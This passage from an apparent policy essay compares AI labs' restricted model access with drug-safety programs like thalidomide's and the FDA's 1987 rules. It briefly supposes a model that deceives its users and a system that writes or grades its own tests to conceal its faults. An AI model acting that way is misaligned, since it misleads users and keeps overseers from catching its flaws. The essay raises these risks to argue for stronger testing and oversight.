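Anthropic took a similar course in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A lab can therefore sell a model widely while limiting who can use its most dangerous skills, provided that the safeguards hold. This weakens the argument that a model with such skills has to stay inside the lab.

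The restrictions on thalidomide mostly protect patients and their future children, so the program can rely on people who want to avoid the harm. Anthropic is trying to protect outsiders from its own customers, some of whom may lie on their applications. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, whereas the FDA can reject a drug company's restrictions as too weak.

The split also does nothing about the model's own conduct. If the underlying model tended to deceive its users, both versions might do so, and vetting a hospital before giving it Mythos would not prevent it. Natalizumab's program, which monitored patients for harm after they had received the drug, suggests that monitoring after access is also necessary.

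*Model access for third-parties* proposes giving selected outside safety researchers access to the same models as a lab's own staff. A comment on the essay said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not at the time have access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research. Another commenter thought that labs could admit outsiders without much extra risk if there were, say, one for every five employees with access. The proposal would provide many of the expert critics that Patel wants without letting millions of strangers try to misuse the model. It would do less than a public release to show people how fast AI is advancing, and researchers who depended on a lab for access might hesitate to criticise it.

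### Early access must not hinder testing

Patients can get a drug early only if this will not interfere with the trials that could support its approval. Applied to a lab, this rule would bar internal use that interferes with testing the system. Researchers who are busy with the next model cannot test the present one, and both tasks compete for computing power. A system that helps to write or grade its own tests could conceal its faults. And a lab that already benefits from a system has less reason to finish testing it, much as women who could get a bone marrow transplant outside a trial had less reason to join one.

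Of the proposed waiting periods, annawang's comes closest to the medical rule, because staff could only test a new version during the ten days. To use that time well, a lab would have to commit enough people and computing power, keep the system away from its own tests and give outside testers the version that staff intended to use.

The medical rule against hindering trials would not constrain a lab that never plans to release a system, because there would be no release tests for internal use to hinder. A literal copy of the rule would therefore miss the systems that cause the most concern. The FDA's 1987 rules avoided this problem by requiring developers to pursue approval diligently, so a developer could not supply an unapproved drug indefinitely without trying to prove that it worked.

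A lab could have a similar duty to test every powerful internal system as thoroughly as one it planned to sell. A lab that kept a system private because criminals could misuse it would still have to show that the system behaved well. If the system failed, as GPT-6.1 did, the lab could use it only for safety research until it passed.
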